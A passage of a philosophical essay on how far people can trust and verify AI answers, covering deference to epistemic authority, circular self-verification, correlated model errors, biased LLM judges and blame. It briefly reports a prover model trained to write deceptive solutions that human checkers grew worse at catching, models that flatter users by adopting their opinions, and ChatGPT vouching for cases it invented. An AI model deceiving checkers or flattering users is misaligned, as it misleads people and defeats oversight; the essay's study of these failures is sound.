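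As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote in its helpful role, even though it had trained only against another model. But they became worse at judging the ones it wrote to deceive. The method therefore makes an honest system easier to check but could make a dishonest one harder to catch. The prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. And the verifier had to learn from problems with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where people most need help checking.

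People can also break a task into parts small enough to check. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarize a few pages at a time, then to summarize the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. A person could check each summary against the short text it was based on without reading the book. But only about 5% of the finished summaries were as good as ones written by people. Small omissions can add up, and a theme that runs through a novel may not stand out on any one page.

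Mistakes in checking add up too. If a conclusion needs 20 parts to be right, and each part that passes a check has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 82%.

The user in the medicine case could ask the system to break its answer into smaller claims. The user can then check the active ingredients against the packaging, and possibly some of the other claims against the leaflets. The hardest claim to check is whether the effect is large enough to be dangerous at this user's dose, and the user should ask a pharmacist about that.

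## How much weight to give a superior source

The pharmacist may disagree with the AI system, or the user may already have an opinion about the two medicines. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, separates the question of how people can recognize a source that knows more than they do from that of how far they should defer to it. A user may rightly think that a system is better informed and still wonder whether their own opinion should count for anything after reading its answer.

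### What makes a source an authority

Jäger defines an epistemic authority relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal, such as true belief or understanding. A source is a recognized authority for someone if they correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help them reach that goal, and it has this ability because it is in a substantially better position than they are. A source that is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. But an authority needn't be an expert, so a grandmother with no expertise on fish can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe.

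By this definition, Clara's system is an authority for her on drug interactions, because she correctly believes that it is much better at these questions than she is. Ben's tampered system isn't an authority for him, however much he trusts it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) adds that authority on a particular question, unlike expertise, depends on whether the source's belief about that question is well founded. A system can be far better than its user on medicines in general and still make up its answer to a particular question.

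The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 for revising the standard view of authority to include "artificial epistemic authorities", AI systems that function as authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that something that can't take responsibility can't be an authority. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". Hauswald's position seems stronger for someone deciding what to believe, because a system's accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone can hold it to account. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also thinks some AI systems could qualify as authorities, but expects few current ones to qualify easily.

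Ferrario and colleagues deny that accuracy alone can make an AI system an expert. They think that a person who successfully makes such a system part of their own thinking forms a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. That may be the right use of the word "expert", but it is a reason to believe the hybrid over the AI alone only if the hybrid is right more often.

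### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose a doctor and an AI system read the same notes and judge whether a patient's swollen leg is due to a blood clot. In such cases the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%. This time the doctor thinks there is a clot, and the AI's answer is that there isn't.

On the preemption view, the doctor should adopt the AI's verdict and stop relying on her own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. For Zagzebski, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" for or against it. The doctor can remember why she suspected a clot, but those reasons should no longer affect what she believes.

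The main argument for preemption is that someone who always follows an authority makes as few mistakes as the authority does, and will usually make more by sometimes departing from it. If the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 27 of those cases and the doctor in seven. The doctor would be right in 90 of the 100 cases if she always followed the AI, but in only 80 if she kept to her own view in a random half of the disagreements.

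Grundmann gives a different argument in *Preemptive Authority*. An expert has usually considered whatever evidence a layperson has, and is better at weighing it. Laypeople who add their own evidence to the expert's verdict may count it twice, or give weight to something the expert had good reason to dismiss. Grundmann compares learning the verdict to learning that a red light is shining on some objects. However red the objects look, their appearance is no longer evidence that they are red.

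Grundmann's version doesn't apply if laypeople have reason to think that they hold evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that several answers are equally rational. Laypeople may also reject a verdict because it contains a contradiction or because most other experts disagree. But they may not reject it merely because it seems absurd, since true answers often seem absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. About 85% of people refuse, although switching raises their chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

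*Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann 2026) defends preemption against ten common challenges. On this view, expert testimony can give laypeople a reason not to use their own reasoning.

### What the doctor's opinion adds

Defenders of the total-evidence view, including Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, think an authority's verdict is a weighty reason that people should combine with their own reasons. The clot example shows how the two views differ. Assume that half of such patients have a clot, and that the doctor and the AI are each as accurate for patients with clots as for those without.

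P(AI is right | they disagree) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

P(AI is right | they agree) = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

The doctor should accept the AI's verdict whether or not it matches her own, as she would under preemption. But if she were always 90% confident in it, she would be overconfident when they disagreed and underconfident when they agreed.

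This matters if she can order another test, because the 34 disagreements include seven of the AI's ten mistakes. If the hospital scanned only those 34 patients, and the scan was always right, 97 patients in 100 would get a correct answer instead of 90.

Grundmann could object to the example's assumption that the doctor's opinion is informative. In the example, she agrees with the AI 70% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. But if the AI has already made the best use of everything in the notes, she may be no more likely to agree with it when it is right than when it is wrong. Her disagreement would then leave the AI's chance of being right at 90%. A hospital could find out from past cases which description fits its own doctors.

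Grundmann also argues that when a layperson and an expert agree, it is safer to rely on the expert alone, because the layperson may be right by luck. But the doctor's 70% accuracy already includes her lucky answers, and her agreement still raises the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 95%.

Several weaker sources can together outweigh a stronger one. If a second doctor with the same record independently agreed with the first, the chance that the AI was right would fall to about 62%, and a third would bring it down to about 41%. Preemptionists can accept this. Grundmann gives the example of 1,000 people who independently do the same calculation. Each is only slightly better than chance, but if they all get the same result, it outweighs a different answer from an expert who is right 90% of the time.

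### Evidence the authority lacks

Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and set off. Bocheński followed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may not have known why Bocheński had chosen the higher altitude.

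A doctor who has examined the patient may also know something that the AI doesn't. Suppose she notices a sign that isn't in the notes. It appears in 80% of patients with a clot and 10% of those without, whatever else is true of them. Because the sign is eight times as likely if there is a clot, the odds that the AI's "no" is right fall from 27:7 to 27:56, or from a probability of 79% to about 33%. The doctor should now believe there is a clot. A sign only twice as common in patients with clots would leave a 66% chance that the AI is right. To change the verdict, the sign has to be almost four times as common.

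In the medicine case, the aunt's experience of taking both medicines without harm is evidence the system may not have had, but it is very weak. If a dangerous combination harms only one person in fifty and the warning is 97% likely to be right, her experience should lower the user's confidence in the warning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It could matter far more if one of the medicines was a skin cream and the system had assumed it was a tablet.

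Lange suggests giving the AI the missing information and asking again. It is best not to mention one's own opinion when doing so, because a system that has learned to please its users may adopt it.

### Lange's rule for AI

Lange proposes a version of the total-evidence view for AI. Users should normally defer to a system that has proved much more reliable than they are, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of these conditions holds:

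1. the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
4. the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This checklist is useful, but in practice it is close to Grundmann's preemption with exceptions. Before the doctor notices the extra sign, none of the four conditions holds, so Lange's rule requires her to defer. It doesn't require her to be less confident than usual, although treating the AI's answer as one reason among others seems to imply that she should be. The third condition also doesn't cover the case of the three doctors, none of whom is as reliable as the AI.

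Lange thinks AI makes several familiar problems with preemption worse. One is that authorities overlook things, and a system's excellent record may lead users to assume it has already considered whatever they know. Preemptionists can answer that people needn't defer when they have reason to think the authority has missed something. This answer helps the doctor, who can see that the sign isn't in the notes, but not a user who can't tell what the system took into account.

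Lackey objects that people raised in an irrational community will choose its leaders as their authorities, and preemption then leaves them no reasons with which to question those leaders. Lange expects this situation to be harder to escape with AI, because AI can shape what people see and gives few signs of its failures. Jäger points out that misguided leaders aren't authorities if authority requires actually knowing more, but admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong leaders. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a further objection, against modified versions of preemption as well.

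A third worry is that a doctor who defers to an opaque system gives up her own reasons and gets only one in return, the system's track record. That record can justify her belief about this patient without teaching her anything about clots. Jäger notes that good teachers don't want pupils simply to replace their own reasons with the teacher's verdict, because pupils come to understand a subject by finding out which of their reasons were good.

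### Do people improve on the AI?

In practice, people often fail to get the benefit shown in the clot example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse where they were less accurate. We would expect this pattern if people override a superior system too often, like the doctor who insists on her own view in half of the disagreements.

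*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 92 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on written cases than those with only conventional resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 lay participants. Given descriptions of medical situations, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. This was partly because participants deferred too little to the models, and partly because some left out important details, so the models were working from incomplete descriptions.

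These trials used models released in 2023 and 2024, and people have less to add when the model is better. If the AI in the clot example were right 99% of the time, it and the doctor would disagree on 304 of every 1,000 patients, and the doctor would be right in only seven of those cases. The hospital would have to investigate about 43 disagreements for each AI mistake it found.

### Losing the skill

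A doctor who relies on AI may also become a worse judge. Lange argues that the total-evidence view reduces this risk, because doctors must watch for reasons not to defer. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* makes a related argument about whole societies. If AI systems reliably give correct answers, people have less incentive to understand the reasons behind them.

Some evidence suggests that staying involved isn't enough to preserve a skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors still did the examination and made the decisions. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.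 The study wasn't randomized, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the drop.

People who rely on AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave GPT-4 to some of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

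Losing skill also makes a person's second opinion less useful. If the doctor's accuracy on clots fell from 70% to 60%, she and the AI would disagree on 42 of every 100 patients instead of 34, but those disagreements would include only six of the AI's ten mistakes instead of seven. At 50%, her disagreement would be no sign that the AI was wrong. She can get some practice, and keep her opinion independent, by writing down her own answer before she looks at the AI's.

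## Using AI to vouch for AI

If pharmacists lose the skill to check an AI system's answers, their hospital might use a second AI system to do it. Patients would then depend on two machines, and the second might be no more trustworthy than the first. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which someone relies on a source to find out whether that source is reliable.

### The driver who only reads the gauge

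Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. In the version that Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, uses, the gauge reads "full" on the first day, and she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
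3. So the gauge is right today.

The next day it reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and again concludes the gauge is right. After ten days she decides that a gauge with such a perfect record must be reliable.

This is bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, since she would have given a broken one the same perfect record. Her mistake is harder to identify. On a simple reliabilist view, she is justified in believing the first statement because her eyesight is reliable, and the second because the gauge is reliable. The third follows from the first two, and generalizing from a run of cases is usually reliable too. Vogel concluded from this that reliabilism is mistaken.

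Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is much wider, arising for any theory on which a source can give people justified beliefs before they have reason to think it reliable. This includes default trust in testimony. Such theories seem to make it far too easy to know that a source is reliable, so Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) imagines testing his colour vision by having someone hold up coloured cards. If a card looks red, he believes it is red and concludes that his colour vision worked, so he knows before the test starts that he will judge himself correct on every card.

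Dan, who has never thought about how reliable his AI system is, could ask it 100 questions about medicines, believe every answer and give it 100 out of 100. That score wouldn't be evidence that the system is reliable, because he would be marking its answers against beliefs he got from it. Clara starts with good evidence that the system is right about 97% of the time, but she can't raise that estimate this way either. If she uses the system for a year without checking any answers, she should still expect about 3% of them to be wrong.

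### Requiring evidence of reliability first

One diagnosis is that Roxanne went wrong as soon as she believed the tank was full. On this view, a source can give people knowledge only if they already know it is reliable.

Barnett defends a version of this view by showing how hard it is to object only at a later step. Suppose Roxanne is justified in believing each reading but not in concluding that the gauge is reliable. A gauge that picked at random from five possible readings would have about a one in ten million chance of being right ten days in a row. If she is justified in believing that all ten readings were right, she can hardly remain unsure whether the gauge is reliable. Barnett thinks it is better to deny that she was justified in believing the readings.

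That doesn't mean she should ignore them. Barnett thinks people should give an untested source's answer a degree of confidence equal to the source's expected reliability (ER), at least when they have no other evidence on the question:

ER = Σ *n*% × P(the source is *n*% reliable)

If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be right half the time, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75%. Someone who is 75% confident in each of its answers will still expect it to be right 75% of the time after a thousand unchecked answers, so they can't use those answers to bootstrap greater confidence in the source.

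This diagnosis causes a problem when people apply it to all their sources. They can't find out whether their senses are reliable without using them, so if they had to know this first, they could never know anything by perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* connects this with the ancient problem of the criterion, which sceptics used to argue that nobody knows anything. Crispin Wright replies that people are entitled to rely on perception without evidence, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. But this may show only that trusting our senses is practical, which a sceptic can accept. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that requiring prior knowledge of reliability over-intellectualizes knowledge. A toddler can surely know that there is a dog in the room without any view about eyesight.

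These objections are much weaker when the source is a machine. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) calls a source basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from it. Perception seems to be basic, but a fuel gauge isn't, because a driver can check it with a dipstick. A chatbot isn't basic either, because pharmacologists can compare its answers about drugs with clinical evidence. People can therefore require evidence of a chatbot's reliability before they trust it, without having to doubt everything else they know. Much of that evidence will be other people's testimony, which raises the regress discussed earlier, but none of it has to come from the chatbot.

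### Tests that could not have come out badly

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that Roxanne's procedure is bad because it could only have turned out well for the gauge. An investigation of a claim is "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows in advance that the investigation won't justify her in believing that the claim is false.
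3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester is in fact a ladies' man and tells only true stories. But it would be absurd for the king to end the evening justified in believing the rumour, since he had ordered convincing stories whether or not it was true.

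Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and found a possible exception, which is that people know they are conscious even though no investigation could show them that they aren't. Titelbaum answers that this case doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody who is conscious lacks justification for believing that they are.

Ruling out no-lose investigations also creates problems. One option is to deny that people are always justified in believing what obviously follows from their justified beliefs. But then Roxanne could be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the two match, which is very odd. Another option is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. A reliabilist can't accept this, because Ben has no way of noticing that someone has tampered with his system. The remaining options are to allow trust in some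 sources without evidence, as Wright does, or to deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything.

Titelbaum's idea is useful even to people who don't want to choose among these theories. Before testing an AI system, they can ask which result would count against it, because the test is pointless if no result would.

### Accepting some circularity

Alston thinks that some circular arguments can justify their conclusions. Suppose someone says they saw a goldfinch, and we want to check. We could look for ourselves or take a photograph, but somebody has to look at the photograph. Any track record for perception depends on perception in this way. Alston argues that such a record can still justify people in believing that perception is reliable, as long as they could be justified in trusting their eyes without already having that belief. It can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts their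 senses, because they would doubt the record too.

The drawback is that bad sources can have equally impressive records. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston later accepted that if gazing into a crystal ball were reliable, its track record could show that it was. He wrote that telling this to people who ask which sources to trust is "to offer a stone instead of bread".

Michael Bergmann also accepts some circular reasoning. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), he concedes that such reasoning can't answer people's doubts about their own faculties, but argues that people don't have these doubts. That may be true of eyesight, but plenty of people doubt chatbots, and for good reasons. Roxanne's case is also a problem for this defence, because she has no doubts about her gauge and still doesn't seem to learn that it is reliable.

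*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that whether it is bad to rely on a source to establish its own reliability depends on how people do it. Using a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability is foolish, and believing that a witness is reliable solely because he says so is dogmatic. But judging a witness critically by a rich body of his own testimony can be reasonable. This fits Titelbaum's idea, because the witness could have failed the test by contradicting himself over a long story. Comparing a chatbot's answers in separate conversations is a similar test.

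But consistency exposes only some kinds of error. Cohen would have noticed if the colours of the cards had kept changing, but not if red things had always looked green to him. A consistency test could also miss a myth that a chatbot learned in training.

### Asking the source about itself

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that Magnus describes, a lawyer was more direct than Roxanne and asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real. Barnett calls this self-verification. The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him about it, since he would say he was honest either way.

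In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. Suppose the island has 30 people of each kind. All the knights and knaves would say yes, and so would about 15 of the fools. The chance that the stranger is a knight has therefore risen from 33% to 40%, but so has the chance that he is a knave. The stranger's next answer still has a 50% chance of being right.

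ChatGPT's reassurance that the lawyer's cases were real was useless if ChatGPT would have confirmed invented cases as readily as genuine ones. The lawyer may not have realized this, so his question wasn't strictly a no-lose investigation. But looking up the citations in a legal database would have been a test that the invented cases could fail.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Unlike the lawyer's question, a separate check can be very useful, even when another model does it. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions about medicines and gets 100 wrong. A second model checks the answers and passes 95% of the right ones. The fewer wrong answers it also passes, the more the check helps. The last row shows a checker that passes everything.

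| Wrong answers the checker passes | Total passed | Right | Wrong | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 925 | 855 | 70 | 7.6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The first checker removes most of the errors. The second removes few because it shares many of the system's blind spots, and adding a third model with the same blind spots wouldn't help. The worst checker also produces the highest pass rate, so a hospital that saw only the pass rates might think that a system whose answers all passed was doing better than one whose answers passed 86.5% of the time.

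The hospital can find out which kind of checker it has by mixing in answers that its pharmacists know are wrong. Those answers should be real AI mistakes, because a checker may easily catch errors people invented for the test and still miss those it would have made itself.

### How often models make the same mistakes

If two models each picked a wrong option at random on a four-option question, they would pick the same one a third of the time. Real models can agree far more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of test results. In one, two related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of such questions, although the paper found no publicly stated connection between them. A checker from a different company may therefore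 make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

The paper also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. This may be partly because the questions they still get wrong are especially misleading. Some of the shared errors may also be right answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong.

Voting among models is less useful when they share errors. If 15 models each had an 80% chance of answering correctly and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

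For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, and the paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That seems too generous. If the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right about 98.7% of the time.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For people it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier research the paper cites. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the typical error by only about 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 32% if the correlation is 0.2. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, because a surprising event makes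 most sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model that grades its own answers, or those of a closely related model, may share their mistakes and favour their style.

*UDA* (2025) describes an experiment in which several large models judged pairs of answers to the same questions. Compared with the other judges, some models greatly overrated their own answers and others underrated them, with biases ranging from −38% to +90%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that all of them favoured their own outputs to some degree, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. Some also seemed to favour the outputs of related models. Among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, nine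 of the 12 scores for how one model rated another's outputs showed a preference.

A model that gives its own answers higher marks isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's marks for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for the answers' real quality. If a model gives its own medical answers 8 out of 10 on average and careful physicians also give them 8, it shows no bias. If the physicians give them 6, it has overrated its answers by two points. This is a sensible way to measure bias, but it requires trustworthy judgments from a source other than the model.

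A developer could also use its own models to measure its progress. Suppose a company's model estimates that AI led 5% of the company's research one year and 30% the next. The model might overestimate AI's share, but a constant bias can't explain the increase by itself, because it would have raised the earlier figure too. The increase is more doubtful if the company replaced the rating model between the two estimates, or if AI's newer work only looked more independent. Having people rate a random sample of the same work would help settle whether the increase is real.

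Grading is even riskier when developers use the same model to train a system and then to test it. Training rewards any answer the grader passes, including wrong ones. The system may therefore learn to produce those wrong answers, which would raise its test score without making it more accurate.

### Breaking the circle

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes the same circle in the use of AI to detect misinformation. To know that a post the system has flagged is misinformation, developers need to know that the system is reliable, but to know that, they need to know which posts are misinformation. The paper points out that developers need independent access to one or the other and can test only a small sample of a system's decisions. It suggests instead that many people who pass on expert knowledge challenge one another's claims, with AI as only one participant. That would help most with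 disputed claims. For routine ones, a random sample can be quite informative, provided the people who check it have evidence that didn't come from the system.

Outcomes are often the best such evidence. Roxanne could drive until the car stopped and see whether the gauge read "empty". Similarly, people can compare election forecasts with the results and run computer code to see whether it crashes. In mathematics, a proof checker can test a proof against fixed rules, so no one has to take the AI's word for it. To test claims about medicines, researchers need records from many patients.

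Test questions with known answers also work, but only if the system hasn't been trained on the answers. Otherwise, a high score may reflect only memorization. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found signs of memorization, but the correlation between the models' errors hardly changed when it repeated its analysis on 414 questions without such signs. Keeping questions secret prevents this problem but doesn't help if an AI system with the same blind spots wrote the answer key.

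Once people have tested a checker in one of these ways, they can reasonably use it to check other AI systems. This is no more circular than calibrating one thermometer against another that has been tested in ice and boiling water. But they should test the checker on the mistakes of the system it will check, because it might catch 90% of one system's errors and only 30% of another's.

A checker is more likely to make different mistakes if it works differently from the AI it checks. For a second opinion, the user in the medicine case would probably do better with a simple program that looks up both medicines in a database of interactions than with another company's chatbot. The database may not include a medicine that came out last month, but the program is unlikely to repeat a myth from the web. If the first chatbot got its answer from the same database, though, looking there again could show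 that the chatbot had misreported the entry, but not that the entry was wrong.

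## Who is to blame when an AI's answer misleads

Suppose the system in the medicine case wrongly answers that the two medicines are safe together. The user takes both without checking anywhere else and ends up in hospital. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what the people involved could have known and done.

### Excusable and negligent beliefs

A false belief is excusable if the person took as much care as others could reasonably expect, and negligent if they didn't. Ben has a very good excuse, because someone had tampered with his system. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, would call a belief like his unjustified and still not blame him for it, which would make that judgment less harsh than it seemed earlier. Dan, who had never thought about how reliable his system was, has a weaker excuse.

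People also criticize each other for believing badly even when no harm results. Suppose a friend believes every health rumour he reads online. He has hurt nobody, so moral blame seems out of place, but you might still tell him off and stop taking his word about health. Philosophers call this epistemic blame. Jessica Brown analyses it as a belief that someone has believed badly and a desire that they hadn't, which lead to reactions such as asking them to defend themselves. Cameron Boult explains it in terms of the expectations people have of one another as sources and judges of information. On his account, you blame the friend when you judge that he has fallen short of these expectations and change how you deal with him, for example by trusting him less.

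Blaming something takes more than trusting it less, since people also stop relying on a broken thermometer. A friend who misleads us is different from the thermometer because he could have understood what others expected of him and met those expectations. This difference makes it hard to blame a chatbot for a false answer, even if we never use it again.

Epistemic, moral and legal blame do not always occur together. A pharmacist who knowingly calls a dangerous drug combination safe has made no mistake in what she believes, but she deserves severe moral blame. A company may have to pay for a defective product even if nobody who worked on it was careless.

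### When the user should have checked

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. On this test, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose 3% of the system's "safe" answers are wrong, and a dangerous combination puts one person in fifty in hospital. The chance of harm from relying on the answer is 0.03 × 0.02, or 0.06%. If a hospital stay is as bad as losing £20,000, the expected loss is £12. A short call to a pharmacist costs most people less than that, so the user should have called. If the user had instead asked when a film starts, and missing it would lose them £10, the same error rate would give an expected loss of 30 pence.

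Warnings and expertise matter because they affect how likely the user should think it is that the answer is wrong. If one of the medicines is rare, and 41% of the system's "safe" answers about rare medicines are wrong, the expected loss is £164. Someone who has read a warning about rare medicines has less excuse for not checking than someone who hasn't. A nurse has less excuse than either, because nurses can recognize a rare medicine and know where to look it up. But a user who could easily check at noon may be unable to at two in the morning.

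Users rarely know these numbers, so the formula can rarely be applied exactly. The formula also tests whether the user acted carelessly, not whether the belief was reasonable. A person can reasonably believe an answer that is 97% likely to be right and still be foolish to take the pills without checking. Some philosophers think high stakes also raise the amount of evidence a person needs in order to know something, while others think the stakes affect only what the person should do.

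### What a speaker owes the person addressed

If the user was careful enough, there may be nobody left to blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event, but nobody is a suitable candidate. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, and one of his examples was a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Critics reply that many such cases are simply accidents.

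Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create a gap that is harder to dismiss. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people, whereas a dangerous driver answers to the whole community. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to her to be right and to have a good reason for telling her so. If she finds the bank shut, she can demand an apology, but a passer-by normally can't. A chatbot's words seem to create the same kind of obligation to its user, but the chatbot seems unable to have obligations, and nobody else seems to have this one. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

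Nickel and others have proposed that the chatbot speaks on behalf of a company. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If Amazon's assistant Alexa orders chocolate for a customer and socks arrive, Amazon owes the customer an apology. But Löhr also imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning from its owner and, according to its manual, needs about a year to adapt. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect. Löhr thinks Amazon isn't responsible for this mistake, because it sold a device that has to learn and doesn't control what the device learns. If the mistakes continued after the first year, Amazon would have broken its promise to supply a working product, which is different from a speaker's obligation to a hearer.

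Löhr concludes that people must either extend the concept of responsibility to chatbots or accept that chatbots don't speak and be left without words for what they do. Löhr prefers the first option. The second seems more workable than Löhr suggests, since philosophers have already described chatbot outputs as proto-assertions or as moves in a game of make-believe. Extending responsibility to the chatbot would also do little for the user in hospital, because the chatbot can't pay damages and can offer only a rote apology.

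The argument against blaming companies also depends heavily on the example of a device that its owner trains. A chatbot that uses the same model to answer everyone's questions about medicines doesn't need a year of training with each user. Its developer can test it before release and stop it from answering questions it gets wrong too often.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

A company can also take on responsibility that it wouldn't otherwise have. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could similarly agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did, even if nobody could predict it.

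A pharmacy chain could likewise promise every customer to treat its chatbot's answers about drug interactions as its own. It would explain an answer on request, contact customers when it discovered a mistake and pay for any harm. Because the chain makes this promise to its customers, it has the kind of obligation Löhr finds missing, one that the customers themselves can demand it meet.

Löhr could reply that a speaker should have good reasons at the time of speaking, whereas the chain may only look into the answer afterwards. This is a real difference, but if the chain had tested the system thoroughly, it would have some reason to stand by the answer. Testing would also help it estimate what the promise would cost. A system that is right 99% of the time makes 10,000 mistakes in a million answers, and a chain that knows how many of these are likely to hurt someone can insure itself. The developer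 of a general chatbot, which answers questions about everything, would find this much harder.

### Developer, pharmacy chain, doctor and user

Suppose a developer sells the system to a pharmacy chain, which offers it to doctors. A doctor asks it about the two medicines and tells the user that they are safe.

The developer is at fault if its tests showed that the system often missed dangerous combinations and the developer hid this from the chain. If the developer told the chain and the chain still offered the system to doctors, the chain bears most of the fault.

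The doctor had the best chance to catch the mistake, and the user could reasonably assume that she had checked the answer. *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025) argues that licensed professionals may use chatbots but should be liable for errors just as if they had made them without AI. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (Gubka, Mindt and Schneider, 2025) similarly argues that researchers who outsource work to AI enhancements are no less responsible for mistakes, though those who made and sold the enhancement may share the responsibility. If the doctor had told the user that the answer came from a chatbot and that she hadn't checked it, she would have been more honest but still at fault, because checking it is part of her job.

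A user who takes a doctor's word has done little wrong, but one who goes straight to the chatbot and ignores a leaflet in the box that names the other medicine is more to blame. Even then, MacCarthy would hold the chatbot's provider to the standard of a human professional, because a person needs a licence to give medical advice.

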